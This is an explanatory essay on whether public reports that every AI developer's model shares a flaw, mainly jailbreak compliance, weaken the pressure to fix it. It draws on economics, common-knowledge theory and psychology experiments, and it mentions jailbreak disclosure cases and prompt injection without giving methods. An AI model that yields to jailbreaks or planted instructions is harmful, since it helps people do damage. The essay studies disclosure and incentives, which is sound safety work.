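# When every AI developer shares a flaw: does knowing it lower the pressure to fix it?

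## What the claim says and what it assumes

AI developers and outside testers regularly publish results on how AI models fail, such as how often a model helps with a dangerous request or flatters a user who is wrong. Often the flaw is shared, meaning that the same kind of failure appears in models from all or nearly all the leading developers, though not always at the same rate. Some people worry that publishing shared flaws does little good. They argue that if no developer looks worse than its rivals, none loses much by releasing a flawed model, and people come to accept the failure as normal. Others expect publication to push developers toward a fix, because the first to fix the flaw would win customers, the flaw would hurt the whole industry's reputation, or governments would step in.

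In an invented case, an outside tester reports in March that one developer's newest model complies with 40 of 100 dangerous requests under a simple jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Newspapers name the company, and a large customer asks when the flaw will be fixed. In April, a second report shows that five rivals' models comply with between 35 and 50 of the same requests. What does the second report change for the first developer?

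Learning that other developers share the flaw doesn't change the developer's own model, which can still help the same people do harm. But it can change what people conclude about the flaw. Customers have no clearly safer supplier to threaten to move to. A journalist who reported the flaw as one company's problem now has to report it as a problem with AI. The developer's own engineers may decide that the problem is hard rather than that they were careless, and they may be right. All of this lowers the pressure on the developer. Some pressure is also added, because a regulator now has reason to think that a rule for every developer is worth the trouble, and whichever developer gets its failure rate down to 5 in 100 will stand out. The claim is that the pressure falls overall.

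Whether April looks better or worse for developers depends on the month it is compared with. It is a relief compared with March, when one company stood alone, but worse for all six than January, when nobody outside had tested anything. So someone can believe that sharing a flaw reduces the pressure from a bad result and still think that testing everyone puts more pressure on developers than testing no one.

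### What a public report adds to private knowledge

Suppose that the six developers had each run the test in-house and kept quiet. The same six facts would exist, and each company would know its own. The April report makes them common knowledge, a term that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in his book *Convention* (1969). Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, gave the standard definition for two people: both know the fact, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. For a larger group, write $K_i(A)$ for the set of situations in which person $i$ knows $A$. Then

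$$K^1(A)=\bigcap_i K_i(A), \qquad K^m(A)=\bigcap_i K_i\big(K^{m-1}(A)\big), \qquad K^*(A)=\bigcap_{m\ge 1} K^m(A).$$

$K^1$ is mutual knowledge, which means everybody knows a fact. $K^*$ is common knowledge, which means everybody also knows that everybody knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who does. If one of them says it aloud to the class, it becomes common knowledge.

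Nobody works through infinitely many levels, but Lewis argued that a public event can stand in for them if everyone knows it happened, everyone who knows this also knows that the others do, and everyone can draw the same conclusion from it. A table of all six developers' results meets these conditions among the developers, specialist journalists, big customers and officials who follow such reports, but not among the general public, most of whom will never see it. Lewis later admitted that "knowledge" was an unfortunate word, since what a group believes in this way may be false. If the test was bad, the six developers and their critics can all wrongly take it for granted that the developers share a flaw.

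While the results stay private, a developer doesn't know whether it is the worst of the six, so it has a reason to fix the flaw before somebody looks. Even if it learns its rivals' results through a leak, "everyone has this problem" will sound like an excuse to a customer who hasn't heard that other developers share the flaw. After publication, the developer can expect the customer to know this, and it can guess that its rivals are no more embarrassed than it is. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) similarly distinguishes benchmarks, which publicly compare systems, from ordinary vulnerability reports, which cover a single defect.

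The private version of the story is close to how AI developers handle some of the most dangerous flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outsiders to find jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), both companies put the findings under non-disclosure agreements, which leave it unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that also works on another company's models may warn that company.

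None of this settles whether common knowledge raises or lowers the pressure to fix a flaw. In a puzzle retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several diners have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see every face but her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell, and hold back dessert, until the messy diners have wiped their faces. With two messy diners, each expects the other to reach for a napkin at the first ring. When neither does, each works out that she must be messy too, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. With $k$ messy diners, it takes $k$ rings. The two diners already knew that someone was messy, but the announcement made this common knowledge, which led them to clean their faces. However, they also wanted clean faces and had to wipe them to get dessert.

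The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in the Harvard Gazette's *Why is your head not exploding?* (2025) that a social norm exists only because everyone knows it exists, so a public violation threatens the norm if nobody punishes the violator. If he is right, a public report of a shared flaw could strengthen or weaken the norm against releasing flawed models, depending on whether anyone punishes the developers.

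### Why separately built models fail alike

Rival developers keep their code private, but they train their models on much of the same public text, build them on variants of one architecture (the transformer), and then use similar methods to make them helpful and teach them to refuse some requests. The resulting models therefore probably have some traits in common.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, where each question had three wrong options, the average pair chose the same one 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. On a second leaderboard, of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often.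 More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If that pattern carries over to safety failures, shared flaws should be most common among frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time.

Evidence from quizzes may not carry over to safeguards, since a wrong answer differs from a safeguard failing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. That isn't evidence about safeguards either. A defective test can also make models fail together. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small exploratory comparison of models from two companies on 46 hard science questions, lists flawed questions as a possible cause of shared errors,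 along with biases from the training data and common misconceptions.

How good an excuse "everyone fails" is depends on whether the developers worked independently. If six teams had worked independently and all failed, an observer could fairly conclude that the problem is very hard. If all six used much the same method, their failure is weaker evidence of that, because the method may be at fault and nobody may have tried another.

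### The four premises

The argument that sharing a flaw lowers the pressure to fix it rests on four premises:

1. How much blame a developer gets for a flaw depends on how it compares with its rivals.
2. A public finding that all of them have the flaw takes that comparison away.
3. Blame was a main reason for the developer to fix the flaw.
4. No other pressure takes its place, whether from laws, lawsuits, customers or damage to the industry as a whole.

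If blame depends on comparing developers, and a shared flaw removes the comparison, it follows only that developers are blamed less. The claim that they will also do less to fix the flaw assumes that blame was much of the pressure to fix it and that no other pressure has replaced it.

The claim assumes that blame is comparative, meaning that people judge a company against its rivals. Some of the people who promote scorecards for AI companies seem to think so too. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, grades nine companies on their safety practices. When the first edition came out in December 2024, one endorsement said that such an index could encourage competitors to adopt better practices. But the reviewers grade against absolute standards, so they can give every company a low grade. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ for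 "existential safety", Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies got an F. The institute quotes one reviewer, David Krueger, as calling AI companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". So experts, at least, can blame a whole industry. It would seriously weaken the premise if ordinary people who had learned that every rival shares a flaw blamed the company just as much as people who hadn't.

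The same grades show that a shared flaw rarely removes the comparison altogether. A D+ is bad but still better than an F, and in the invented case a customer could still prefer the model that fails 35 times to the one that fails 50 times. People can also judge a developer against its own last model or its own promises. If buyers and journalists kept ranking developers by failure rate, that would be evidence against the idea that sharing a flaw removes the comparison. It would be stronger evidence if a developer fixed a shared flaw and visibly gained by it, because the flaw being shared would have given that developer a chance to stand out.

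The testimony is mixed on the premise that blame drives repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers like to boast of models that withstand outside attack, so admitting to a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, hurts their reputation. This supports the premise insofar as reputation clearly matters to these companies. But by their account, developers respond by playing down the severity of findings and keeping them confidential. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. If fear of blame mostly produces silence, then reducing that fear might do little harm, and might even make developers franker. Direct evidence against the premise would be developers repairing flaws that no outsider has found, or repairing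 known ones at the same speed before and after the news that rivals have them too.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates the other pressures by contrasting AI developers with drug companies. Drug companies compete hard and are in a hurry, but regulators can refuse approval, injured patients can sue, and doctors prefer medicines with a safety record. Learning that a rival's drug is also dangerous doesn't reduce any of these pressures on a company. The paper argues that AI development lacks these stabilizing pressures.

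That was in August 2025, and at least one sharp exception has appeared since then. In 2026 the US government reportedly suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, over its ability to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic then opened a channel through which anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of that model without signing a non-disclosure agreement, while its program for weapons jailbreaks stayed closed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk does. This is only one example from one company, and a reporting channel doesn't itself fix the flaw. More cases like it would disprove the premise, especially if a law, a lawsuit or lost sales put pressure on a developer even though every rival had the same flaw.

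Damage to the whole industry's reputation is another possible source of pressure, since a flaw in everyone's models could make customers wary of all of them, but it may not lead developers to fix the flaw. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that when customers can judge the industry more easily than an individual product, each firm can take fewer precautions and rely on its competitors' reputation, so a shared reputation can reduce care. This also makes evidence harder to interpret, because developers might neglect a shared flaw by free-riding in this way even if no one has become more lenient towards them.

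### Three reasons a flaw can persist

Suppose that a year later all six models still fail the test. The developers may not care, they may care but not know how to fix the flaw, or they may be fixing it slowly, with the 40 failures now down to 30. Only the first explanation directly fits the claim, and one round of testing can't distinguish it from the other two.

Repeated tests on comparable terms can show that repair is slow. It is harder to tell whether developers are indifferent or unable to fix the flaw, because that depends on whether they have a usable remedy they aren't using, which is disputed. Google has said that jailbreaks are a poor fit for disclosure programs because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, citing methods that let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If they are right,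 indifference explains some of the failures that are now attributed to inability.

A developer that can't fix a flaw can still delay the model, restrict who uses it, or keep it away from tasks where the flaw is dangerous. Being unable to fix the flaw therefore explains why it exists, but not why the developer released the model. The claim can also be true when developers are slowly fixing the flaw, if a company would have fixed it faster had it been the only one with the problem. A falling failure rate therefore doesn't rule out reduced pressure.

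### Drift and calculation

In what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called normalization of deviance, people gradually accept a known departure from safe practice because no disaster has followed. The term is best known from the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Each time nothing goes wrong, the departure looks less like a risk and more like normal practice.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) took the idea from an essay about AI by Johann Rehberger. Willison was concerned about prompt injection, in which a model obeys text that someone has planted in a web page or other material it reads, as if its user had written it. He asked whether anyone would care without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm. Rehberger's answer was that companies become less cautious because "it worked last time", and mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

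A developer may expect milder consequences for shipping a model with the flaw, while still thinking the flaw is as dangerous as before. It can reason this way quite openly. For example, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that some companies define the risk they will tolerate by how much a new model adds to the risk from existing ones. In normalization, by contrast, the developer's estimate of the danger falls, possibly without anyone making a decision. A fine, or a rival's successful fix, should change the calculating developer's mind fairly quickly, whereas people who no longer see a departure from safe practice may carry on until there is an accident.

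A single company can come to accept a flaw because nothing has gone wrong yet, so an example of this normalization is not yet evidence that sharing a flaw makes things worse. Sharing could plausibly speed up normalization, though, if each developer is reassured by its competitors' months without an incident as well as its own. When the models have the same weakness for the same reasons, and no serious attacker has yet tried any of them, the competitors' records add little evidence that the flaw is safe to leave.

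## Economic models of blame shared among competitors

Economists noticed long before AI that people may judge a failure by how many others failed the same way. In *The general theory of employment, interest and money* (1936), John Maynard Keynes described the long-term investor who ignores the crowd. If such an investor does badly in the short run, which Keynes thought very likely, "he will not receive much mercy". Keynes concluded that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". This goes further than the claim about AI developers, because it implies that failing with everyone else can be better for reputation than being right alone. Economists have since worked out when a sensible employer would judge people this way.

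### Two managers and one mistake

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who care about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information, which can be rational for them even though it is bad for society. The calculation below puts numbers into a simple version of this model from *Reputational Herding*, a set of lecture slides (Moreno de Barreda, 2011).

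Ann and Ben are managers who each decide whether to make the same investment, which is equally likely to turn out well or badly. Each manager is equally likely to be smart or dumb, and nobody knows which, not even the managers. Each gets a private hint about the investment. A smart manager's hint is right 80% of the time, and a dumb manager's hint is no better than a coin toss. If Ann and Ben are both smart, they get the same hint, because they look at the same facts and the same surprises mislead them. Otherwise their hints are independent, given how the investment will turn out. Ann chooses first, Ben sees her choice and makes his own, and then everyone sees the result. Each manager wants to look smart and doesn't care about the money.

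Suppose for now that their employer takes each choice as an honest report of that manager's hint, and that Ann was right and Ben was wrong. They can't both be smart, since they would have had the same hint. That leaves these possibilities:

- Ann is dumb and Ben is smart: 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.025
- Ann is smart and Ben is dumb: 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1
- Both are dumb: 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

Ben is smart in only 0.025 out of a total of 0.1875, so the employer's estimate of the chance that he is smart falls from 0.5 to 0.13. If Ann was wrong too, it becomes possible again that both are smart, and

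$$\Pr(\text{Ben smart}\mid\text{both wrong})=\frac{0.05+0.025}{0.05+0.025+0.025+0.0625}\approx 0.46.$$

The same method gives Ben's reputation in the other two cases:

| | Ben was wrong | Ben was right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chose differently | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Ann chose the same | 0.46 | 0.65 |

Failing along with Ann still hurts Ben's reputation, but only about a tenth as much as failing alone. The employer is lenient because agreement is a sign of ability. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) explain in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* that the employer attributes a shared mistake to an unlucky hint that two well-informed people both received.

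With these numbers, Ben does better by being right alone (0.53) than by being wrong with Ann (0.46), which is the reverse of Keynes's ranking. But Keynes's ranking holds whenever even smart managers are right less than 75% of the time. If they are right 60% of the time, being right alone leaves Ben at 0.40, while being wrong with Ann raises him to 0.57. So the harder people think a problem is, the less a shared failure should count against anyone. If the same reasoning applies to AI, developers benefit when the public believes that nobody knows how to stop jailbreaks.

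Suppose Ann invests but Ben's hint is bad. The two hints cancel out, so Ben thinks the investment is equally likely to succeed or fail. If he follows his own hint, his reputation ends up at 0.13 or 0.53, an average of 0.33. If he copies Ann, it ends up at 0.46 or 0.65, an average of 0.56, so he copies her. An employer who understands this will stop judging Ben by his choice, and his reputation will stay at 0.5 whether the investment succeeds or fails. That is still better than 0.33, so he keeps copying her. In Bikhchandani and Sharma's phrase, conformity "preserves the fog" around a manager's ability. It also wastes Ben's hint, which was as likely to be right as Ann's.

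### Copying without sharing blame

Scharfstein and Stein thought that managers would copy each other only if smart managers tended to make the same mistakes. In a 2000 comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this is true only in a special case, which in the example is when the investment is exactly as likely to succeed as to fail.

To see why, suppose the investment has a 60% chance of success and all the hints are independent, even between two smart managers. Ben's reputation is then 0.62 if he is right and 0.29 if he is wrong, whatever Ann does. If Ann invests and Ben's hint is bad, the two hints cancel out and he again thinks success is 60% likely. Investing gives him an average reputation of 0.48, compared with 0.42 for staying out, so he copies her again.

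This time, though, Ben copies Ann only because she is probably right. An outsider would have trouble telling the two situations apart, since in both everybody makes the same choice and sometimes they are all wrong. But a public report that everyone failed helps Ben's reputation only if competent people tend to make the same mistakes. If the hints are independent, the report doesn't help him. So Ottaviani and Sørensen's correction makes copying easier to explain, but it doesn't extend the leniency that the claim about AI developers relies on.

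They also found cases where managers copy only if they can share the blame. If some managers in the original even-odds example have private reasons to think well of their own ability, a manager who puts her chance of being smart above 0.67 follows her own hint, even against a colleague's choice. Between 0.55 and 0.67 she copies only if smart managers get the same hints, and below 0.55 she copies either way. AI developers test their own models before release and probably know more about them than buyers do, so a developer with good safeguards may well want to act differently from its competitors.

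Reputation seems to affect stock analysts in a similar way. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* compares award-winning analysts with runners-up of similar ability. The results broadly fit a model in which people with high reputations herd less and closely correlated information makes herding more likely.

### Where developers differ from managers

The employer's leniency depends on smart managers being more alike in their mistakes than dumb ones. AI models may be like this, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their wrong answers. However, companies can also fail alike because they all took the same shortcut. If two dumb managers also get the same hint as each other, perhaps because they read the same bad newsletter, being wrong with Ann leaves Ben at 0.33 instead of 0.46, and being wrong alone leaves him at 0.20 instead of 0.13. Ann's failure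 still helps him, but much less. A rival's failure should therefore excuse an AI developer more when people blame the shared flaw on a hard problem than when they blame it on a common habit of cutting corners.

Copying is a worse fit. Models share flaws mostly because their developers used similar data and methods, not because one developer saw a flaw in a rival's model and wanted to blend in. Bikhchandani and Sharma use the term "spurious herding" for similar decisions by people who face similar problems with similar information and don't influence each other. The decision to release a model is closer to Ben's. A developer that delays while its rivals ship with the same flaw will look foolish if nothing goes wrong. If it ships too and something does go wrong, its rivals will share the blame.

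The employer in the model also wants to know only whether Ben is smart, whereas someone harmed by an AI model may not care whether its developer was clever but unlucky. And Ben can't undo his mistake, but a developer can repair a flaw after the bad news comes out. The economic model gives a reason people might blame the developer less, but it doesn't include repair, so it can't be used to predict whether less blame means less repair.

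### Less blame doesn't have to mean less repair

The following example is made up and comes from none of these economists. Five developers' models each fail a safety test 10% of the time. For every percentage point by which buyers think a developer is worse than the average of its rivals, it loses 10. For every point in the failure rate that buyers attribute to the industry as a whole, it loses 5, because some customers give up on AI altogether. It also loses 1 in direct costs, such as refunds, for every point of its own actual failure rate. Once a tester has published the developer's own rate $x$, and buyers believe that its four rivals average $r$, its loss is

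$$L=10\max(0,\,x-r)+5\cdot\frac{x+4r}{5}+x.$$

Suppose the tester has published results for only one developer, and buyers assume that the others fail 2% of the time. The developer loses 80 for being 8 points worse than its rivals, 18 for the industry average of 3.6%, and 10 in direct costs, for a total of 108. Cutting its failure rate by one point would save it 12, of which 10 comes from the comparison with rivals, 1 from the industry average (which falls by only a fifth of a point), and 1 from direct costs.

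Then the tester publishes everyone's results, and buyers learn that all five are at 10%. The developer's loss falls to 60 because buyers no longer think it is worse than its rivals, and cutting one point now saves it only 2. This matches the claim's prediction, but it depends on the "max" in the formula, which gives a developer nothing for being better than its rivals. If buyers reward a better developer at the same rate as they punish a worse one, the loss still falls to 60, but cutting a point continues to save 12.

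| What the tester has published | Developer's loss | Saved by cutting one point, if beating rivals earns nothing | Saved by cutting one point, if it earns a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (buyers assume that everyone is at 2%) | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| One developer's results | 108 | 12 | 12 |
| All five developers' results | 60 | 2 | 12 |

Sharing a flaw with competitors can nearly halve a developer's loss without changing its incentive to fix the flaw. Knowing that the flaw is shared lowers that incentive only if buyers punish the worst developer without rewarding the best. Some buyers may do this, such as a purchasing department that only checks that a supplier isn't unusually bad and then chooses on price.

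The claim would also hold if buyers were willing to reward a fix but couldn't verify it. The developer would then save only the 1 in direct costs. A fix is harder to verify when failures are rarer. By a standard statistical formula, a tester needs about 430 attempts on each model to have an 80% chance of telling a 5% failure rate from a 10% one. Telling a rate of 1 in 200,000 from a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 4.7 million attempts on each. The claim is therefore more plausible for rare failures than for common ones such as many jailbreaks, where tests have already found differences between developers' models.

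Even when buyers don't reward the best developer, the low pressure may not last. Suppose one of the five cuts its failure rate to 5% for its own reasons, such as a lawsuit or a cheap new method. For each of the other four, the average of its rivals drops to 8.75%. Each is now 1.25 points worse than that average and loses 12.5 as a result, so cutting the next point saves it 12 again. The difficulty is getting one developer to go first, since the first saves only 2 per point.

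### The reputation of a whole industry

The example also gives every developer a stake in the industry average. That average is a form of collective reputation, the standing that all the firms in an industry share. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1993) modeled how such a reputation forms and why it can be hard to repair. In his model, a group's reputation matters because outsiders see only part of what each member has done. Outsiders who saw everything would judge each member on its own record and ignore the group, while members would have no reason to protect the group's name if outsiders saw nothing.

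In the model, a customer meets a supplier and offers it either a valuable job, on which cheating would do a lot of damage, or a lesser job, on which it would do less. Some suppliers never cheat, some always do, and the rest are opportunists who do whatever pays. An opportunist earns $B$ on the valuable job and $b$ on the lesser one, plus $G$ if it cheats. In the simplest version, each later customer has a probability $x$ of finding out that a supplier has cheated before, and $\delta$ is how much the supplier values income in the next period compared with income now. If customers trust suppliers with clean records, an opportunist stays honest as long as

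$$G < x\,\delta\,(B-b).$$

The right-hand side is the loss the opportunist risks by cheating, calculated as the chance that a customer finds out multiplied by the value of the better job it would then lose. With $B-b=10$ and $\delta=0.9$, a supplier that customers catch half the time stays honest unless cheating pays more than 4.5. If they catch it a tenth of the time, it cheats whenever cheating pays more than 0.9.

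If customers instead start out expecting most suppliers to cheat, they offer everyone the lesser job. A clean record then brings no better offer, so the opportunists cheat, as customers expected. The trusting and distrustful outcomes can both be stable with the same suppliers and payoffs. A group can also fall from trust into distrust. If every supplier cheats in a single period, suspicion can last so long that honesty isn't worthwhile for newcomers either, so they cheat too and the suspicion never ends. A one-period crackdown won't necessarily restore trust. Tirole called this an example and left open whether corruption generally grows faster than it shrinks.

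This theory challenges the idea that a shared flaw is comfortable for developers. Customers who have stopped trusting AI may give every developer's model the lesser job, such as drafting payments but not sending them. All the developers then lose money, including those with the best safeguards.

Each developer can leave the repair to others. Suppose that buyers in the five-developer example can't tell the developers apart, so only the industry average and direct costs matter. If all five cut their failure rates by one point, each saves 6, with 5 coming from the industry average and 1 from direct costs. A developer that cuts a point alone saves 2, and the other four save 1 each without doing anything. If cutting a point costs 4, they would all gain from doing it together, but none would gain from doing it alone. The problem would be worse with ten developers, because one acting alone would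 save only 1.5. The chemical industry has faced the same problem, because one company's accident can make the public distrust all of them. Free-riding is harder when buyers can compare developers. In the original example, when one developer cuts a point, each of the others becomes 0.25 points worse than its rivals. That costs it 2.5, which is more than the 1 it saves from the better industry average.

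Distrust can also make a real fix worthless to the developer that made it, because customers who have given up on the whole industry may keep offering that developer the lesser job. Publishing results for named models should help, because it raises $x$, the chance that customers find out about an individual developer's record. By Tirole's reasoning, regular public testing could strengthen each developer's incentive to fix the flaw even if every developer fails the first round. The theory fits AI less well where developers don't know how to remove a flaw, since Tirole's opportunists can always choose to be honest.

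### When there are too many to punish

*Too many to fail*, by Acharya and Yorulmazer, models how a regulator responds to bank failures. If only a few banks fail, healthy banks can buy them and the regulator doesn't need to step in. If many fail at once, there aren't enough healthy buyers, and the regulator does better by rescuing some or all of the failed banks. Banks that foresee this have a reason to take the same risks, so that if they fail, they fail together. The regulator might like to promise in advance not to rescue them, but it would want to break that promise once many banks had failed.

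For AI, the equivalent would be a regulator that threatens to withdraw any model with a dangerous flaw. If only one model has the flaw, its users can move to a rival. If every model has it, carrying out the threat would leave everyone without a model, so developers may doubt that the regulator would do it. This problem applies mainly to punishments that take the service away. A regulator can fine every developer, or order them all to make repairs, without cutting off their customers.

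Real governments do seem to go easier on failing banks when other banks are weak. In *Too Many to Fail*, Brown and Dinç (2011) studied the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging markets in the 1990s. Governments took over or closed 40 of the 164 private banks in this group. Brown and Dinç estimate that the rate of takeovers and closures was about 15% to 40% higher when the other banks in the country were relatively healthy (at the 75th percentile) than when they were relatively weak (at the 25th). Governments were more lenient when the banks were larger and when the country had a large budget deficit, which suggests that lack of money was part of the reason.

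The study could have found the opposite. As Brown and Dinç point out, a weak banking system could also make a government act more aggressively, to stop the trouble from spreading. Similarly, a flaw in every AI model gives a regulator more reason to act as well as more reason to hesitate. The study measured what governments did, not how banks responded, so it supports the idea that regulators are lenient towards shared failures but doesn't show that banks took more risks as a result.

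Philippon and Wang (2021), in *Let the Worst One Fail*, argue that regulators can keep pressure on firms even if they can't let most of an industry collapse. In their model, the total size of a rescue depends on the banks' total capital shortfall, and the government can't credibly promise to spend less. But it can choose how to divide the money. If banks that did better than the median get more and the worst get less, each bank tries to stay out of the bottom half, even though it knows the government will save the industry. If each bank's rescue depended only on its own results, no credible policy could stop the banks from taking as much risk as possible.

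The reward for beating rivals works the same way in the five-developer example. A regulator that can't withdraw six models could still restrict the worst of them, or allow the best to be used where the others are not. In Philippon and Wang's model, the reward works best when one bank can easily take over another's business. It would probably work better for general-purpose chatbots, which customers can switch between fairly easily, than for a model that a company has built deep into its own software.

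### How common knowledge can help critics

A customer who wants a flaw fixed may have too little influence alone, and an official may not want to be the only one challenging a powerful industry. In an article for CASBS, a research center at Stanford University, the political scientist Michael Chwe recalls that people studying collective action in the late 1980s mostly worried about free-riding and paid less attention to how people communicate. Chwe argues that social change is also a problem of coordination, because people may be willing to act if others do and lack only the confidence that others will.

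Suppose five large customers have each seen a developer's model fail, and each would refuse to renew its contract if it expected at least two of the others to refuse. A customer that knows only about its own bad experience has little reason to expect this. A public report makes the flaw common knowledge among the five, so each has some reason to think the others might refuse too.

The five customers could now refuse together, or they could all renew. If each expects the others to renew, renewing is the sensible choice, and the report has only confirmed that everyone puts up with the flaw. *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities* quotes Chwe's remark, which applies to both outcomes, that he is more likely to support a system, whether "existing or insurgent", the more other people support it.

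The developers are in a similar position. Once all five know that they all have a 10% failure rate, each can see that the others would also gain from a joint repair, which may make an agreement easier to reach. Each can also see that none of them has acted yet. A table of failure rates gives everyone common knowledge of the flaw, but not of what anyone intends to do about it. For intentions to become common knowledge, customers would have to announce publicly that they won't renew, or a regulator would have to set a deadline for every developer.

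## Experiments on how people judge common and repeated wrongdoing

The economic models describe people who calculate blame. Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested how people actually judge a wrong that many others commit, or one they have already heard about several times. Their experiments bear on two premises, that people blame a company by comparing it with its rivals and that a shared flaw removes that comparison. The experiments do not show whether a company that gets less blame does less to fix the flaw.

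### Blame when rivals have failed too

Lei, Dawar and Canlı (2012) ran the closest test of the claim in *Base-rate information in consumer attributions of product-harm crises*. They studied how much consumers blame a brand for a harmful product when such crises are common or rare in its industry. People who already thought well of the brand blamed it less when crises were common, but only if they were told that this crisis was similar to the others. For people who already thought badly of the brand, information about the industry did not change how much they blamed it.

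For well-regarded brands, the result reversed when people heard nothing about whether the crises were similar. They then blamed the brand less when crises were rare, apparently because they saw its crisis as an exception. So "every model falls for this same jailbreak" should help a developer that people like, while "AI companies are always in trouble" could hurt it. A table of six developers' results on one test is like the first claim, since it shows that the failure is common and that the developers share the same one.

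People also seem willing to accept this excuse more than once. Those who had excused a brand's first crisis because similar crises were common in its industry tended to excuse the second too, while those who had treated the first as an exception were unlikely to see the second that way.

This supports the claim, but only for companies with a good reputation. According to Quirk's, a trade magazine for market researchers, consumers look harder for other causes when they like the brand. A business that has chosen one developer over five others presumably thinks well of it, so the customers with the most influence over a developer may also be the most willing to excuse it.

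There seems to be no comparable experiment on AI developers, though one would be easy to run. All participants would read that a developer's model complied with 40 of 100 dangerous requests. One group would read nothing else, a second would also read that five rivals' models each complied with between 35 and 50, and a third would read that the rivals' models each complied with about 5. If all three groups blamed the developer equally, that would count against the claim that knowing a flaw is shared lowers the pressure to fix it.

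### What "everyone does it" changes

*The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindström, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments in which people treated how common a behavior is as a clue to how moral it is. They did this for both selfish and generous behavior, and thought selfish acts deserved less punishment when they were common.

Surveys show the same link. In *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people*, more than 35,000 people in 31 countries rated eight questionable behaviors, such as cheating on taxes. People tended to find a behavior easier to justify if they thought it was frequent. But a survey can't show which belief came first, and someone who cheats on taxes has a motive to believe everyone does.

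A more detailed set of experiments suggests that learning a behavior is common mostly changes how acceptable people think others find it. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 2,671 people. Participants read short invented stories about behavior such as talking in a library, cheating on a test or stealing a coworker's lunch. In five of the studies, they rated each behavior, answered trivia questions, and then rated it again after learning that either 80% or 20% of the people in the story were doing it. The table shows how far the ratings of bad or disapproved behavior moved, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small shift and 0.8 is a large one.

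| What people rated | After hearing that 80% do it | After hearing that 20% do it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether most people approve | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| How moral other people think it is | +0.47 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| How moral they themselves think it is | +0.007 (not significant) | −0.08 |
| How likely they would be to do it | +0.08 | −0.12 |

Learning that a bad behavior was common made people much more likely to think that others approved of it, but didn't change their own moral judgment. For behavior that harmed someone, their own judgment became slightly harsher regardless of how common they were told it was.

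If this carries over to AI, most people who read that every developer ships the same flaw will think shipping it is as wrong as before. But each may conclude that everyone else now accepts it. That could lower the pressure on developers, because each of the five customers in the earlier example will renew its contract if it thinks the others don't mind.

Knowing that a flaw is common may affect how people judge it more inside the AI industry than outside it. Goldring and Heiphetz (2020) found that people judge behavior as more moral when it is common in their own group, and that its frequency in other groups has a significantly weaker effect. Their experiments used invented behaviors in invented groups and then health behaviors in different racial groups. An engineer at one AI company may well see engineers at other AI companies as peers, whereas a member of the public probably won't. If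 so, the people who decide whether to fix a flaw would also be the most likely to relax on hearing that every lab has it.

### Hearing the same bad news again

A flaw in every model can also produce a long run of similar news stories. In *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) tested the effect of such repetition in people's daily lives. For 15 days, they texted 607 American adults five headlines a day about corporate wrongdoing and paid them to reply with how interesting they found each one. On day 16, participants rated how unethical the behavior was in eight false headlines they had already seen between one and 15 times, mixed with eight new ones. The average rating was 79.40 out of 100 for the repeated headlines and 80.85 for the new ones.

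This is the moral repetition effect, and it is tiny, with a standardized effect size of 0.12. If people's differences followed a normal curve, about 55% of them judged the repeated wrongs more leniently and 45% judged them more harshly. Further repetition made people more lenient, but by quickly shrinking amounts. In the formula that Pillai and colleagues fitted to their data, the rating falls by 1.1 points between the first viewing of a headline and the fourth, and by another 1.1 between the fourth and the sixteenth.

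Most of the change came from people feeling less angry about wrongs they had read about before, and a smaller part came from the wrongs seeming less unusual. People also found the false headlines more believable, with ratings rising from 47 to 51 on a 100-point scale of truth. Repeated reports of a flaw might therefore do more to convince people that it exists than to make them forgive it.

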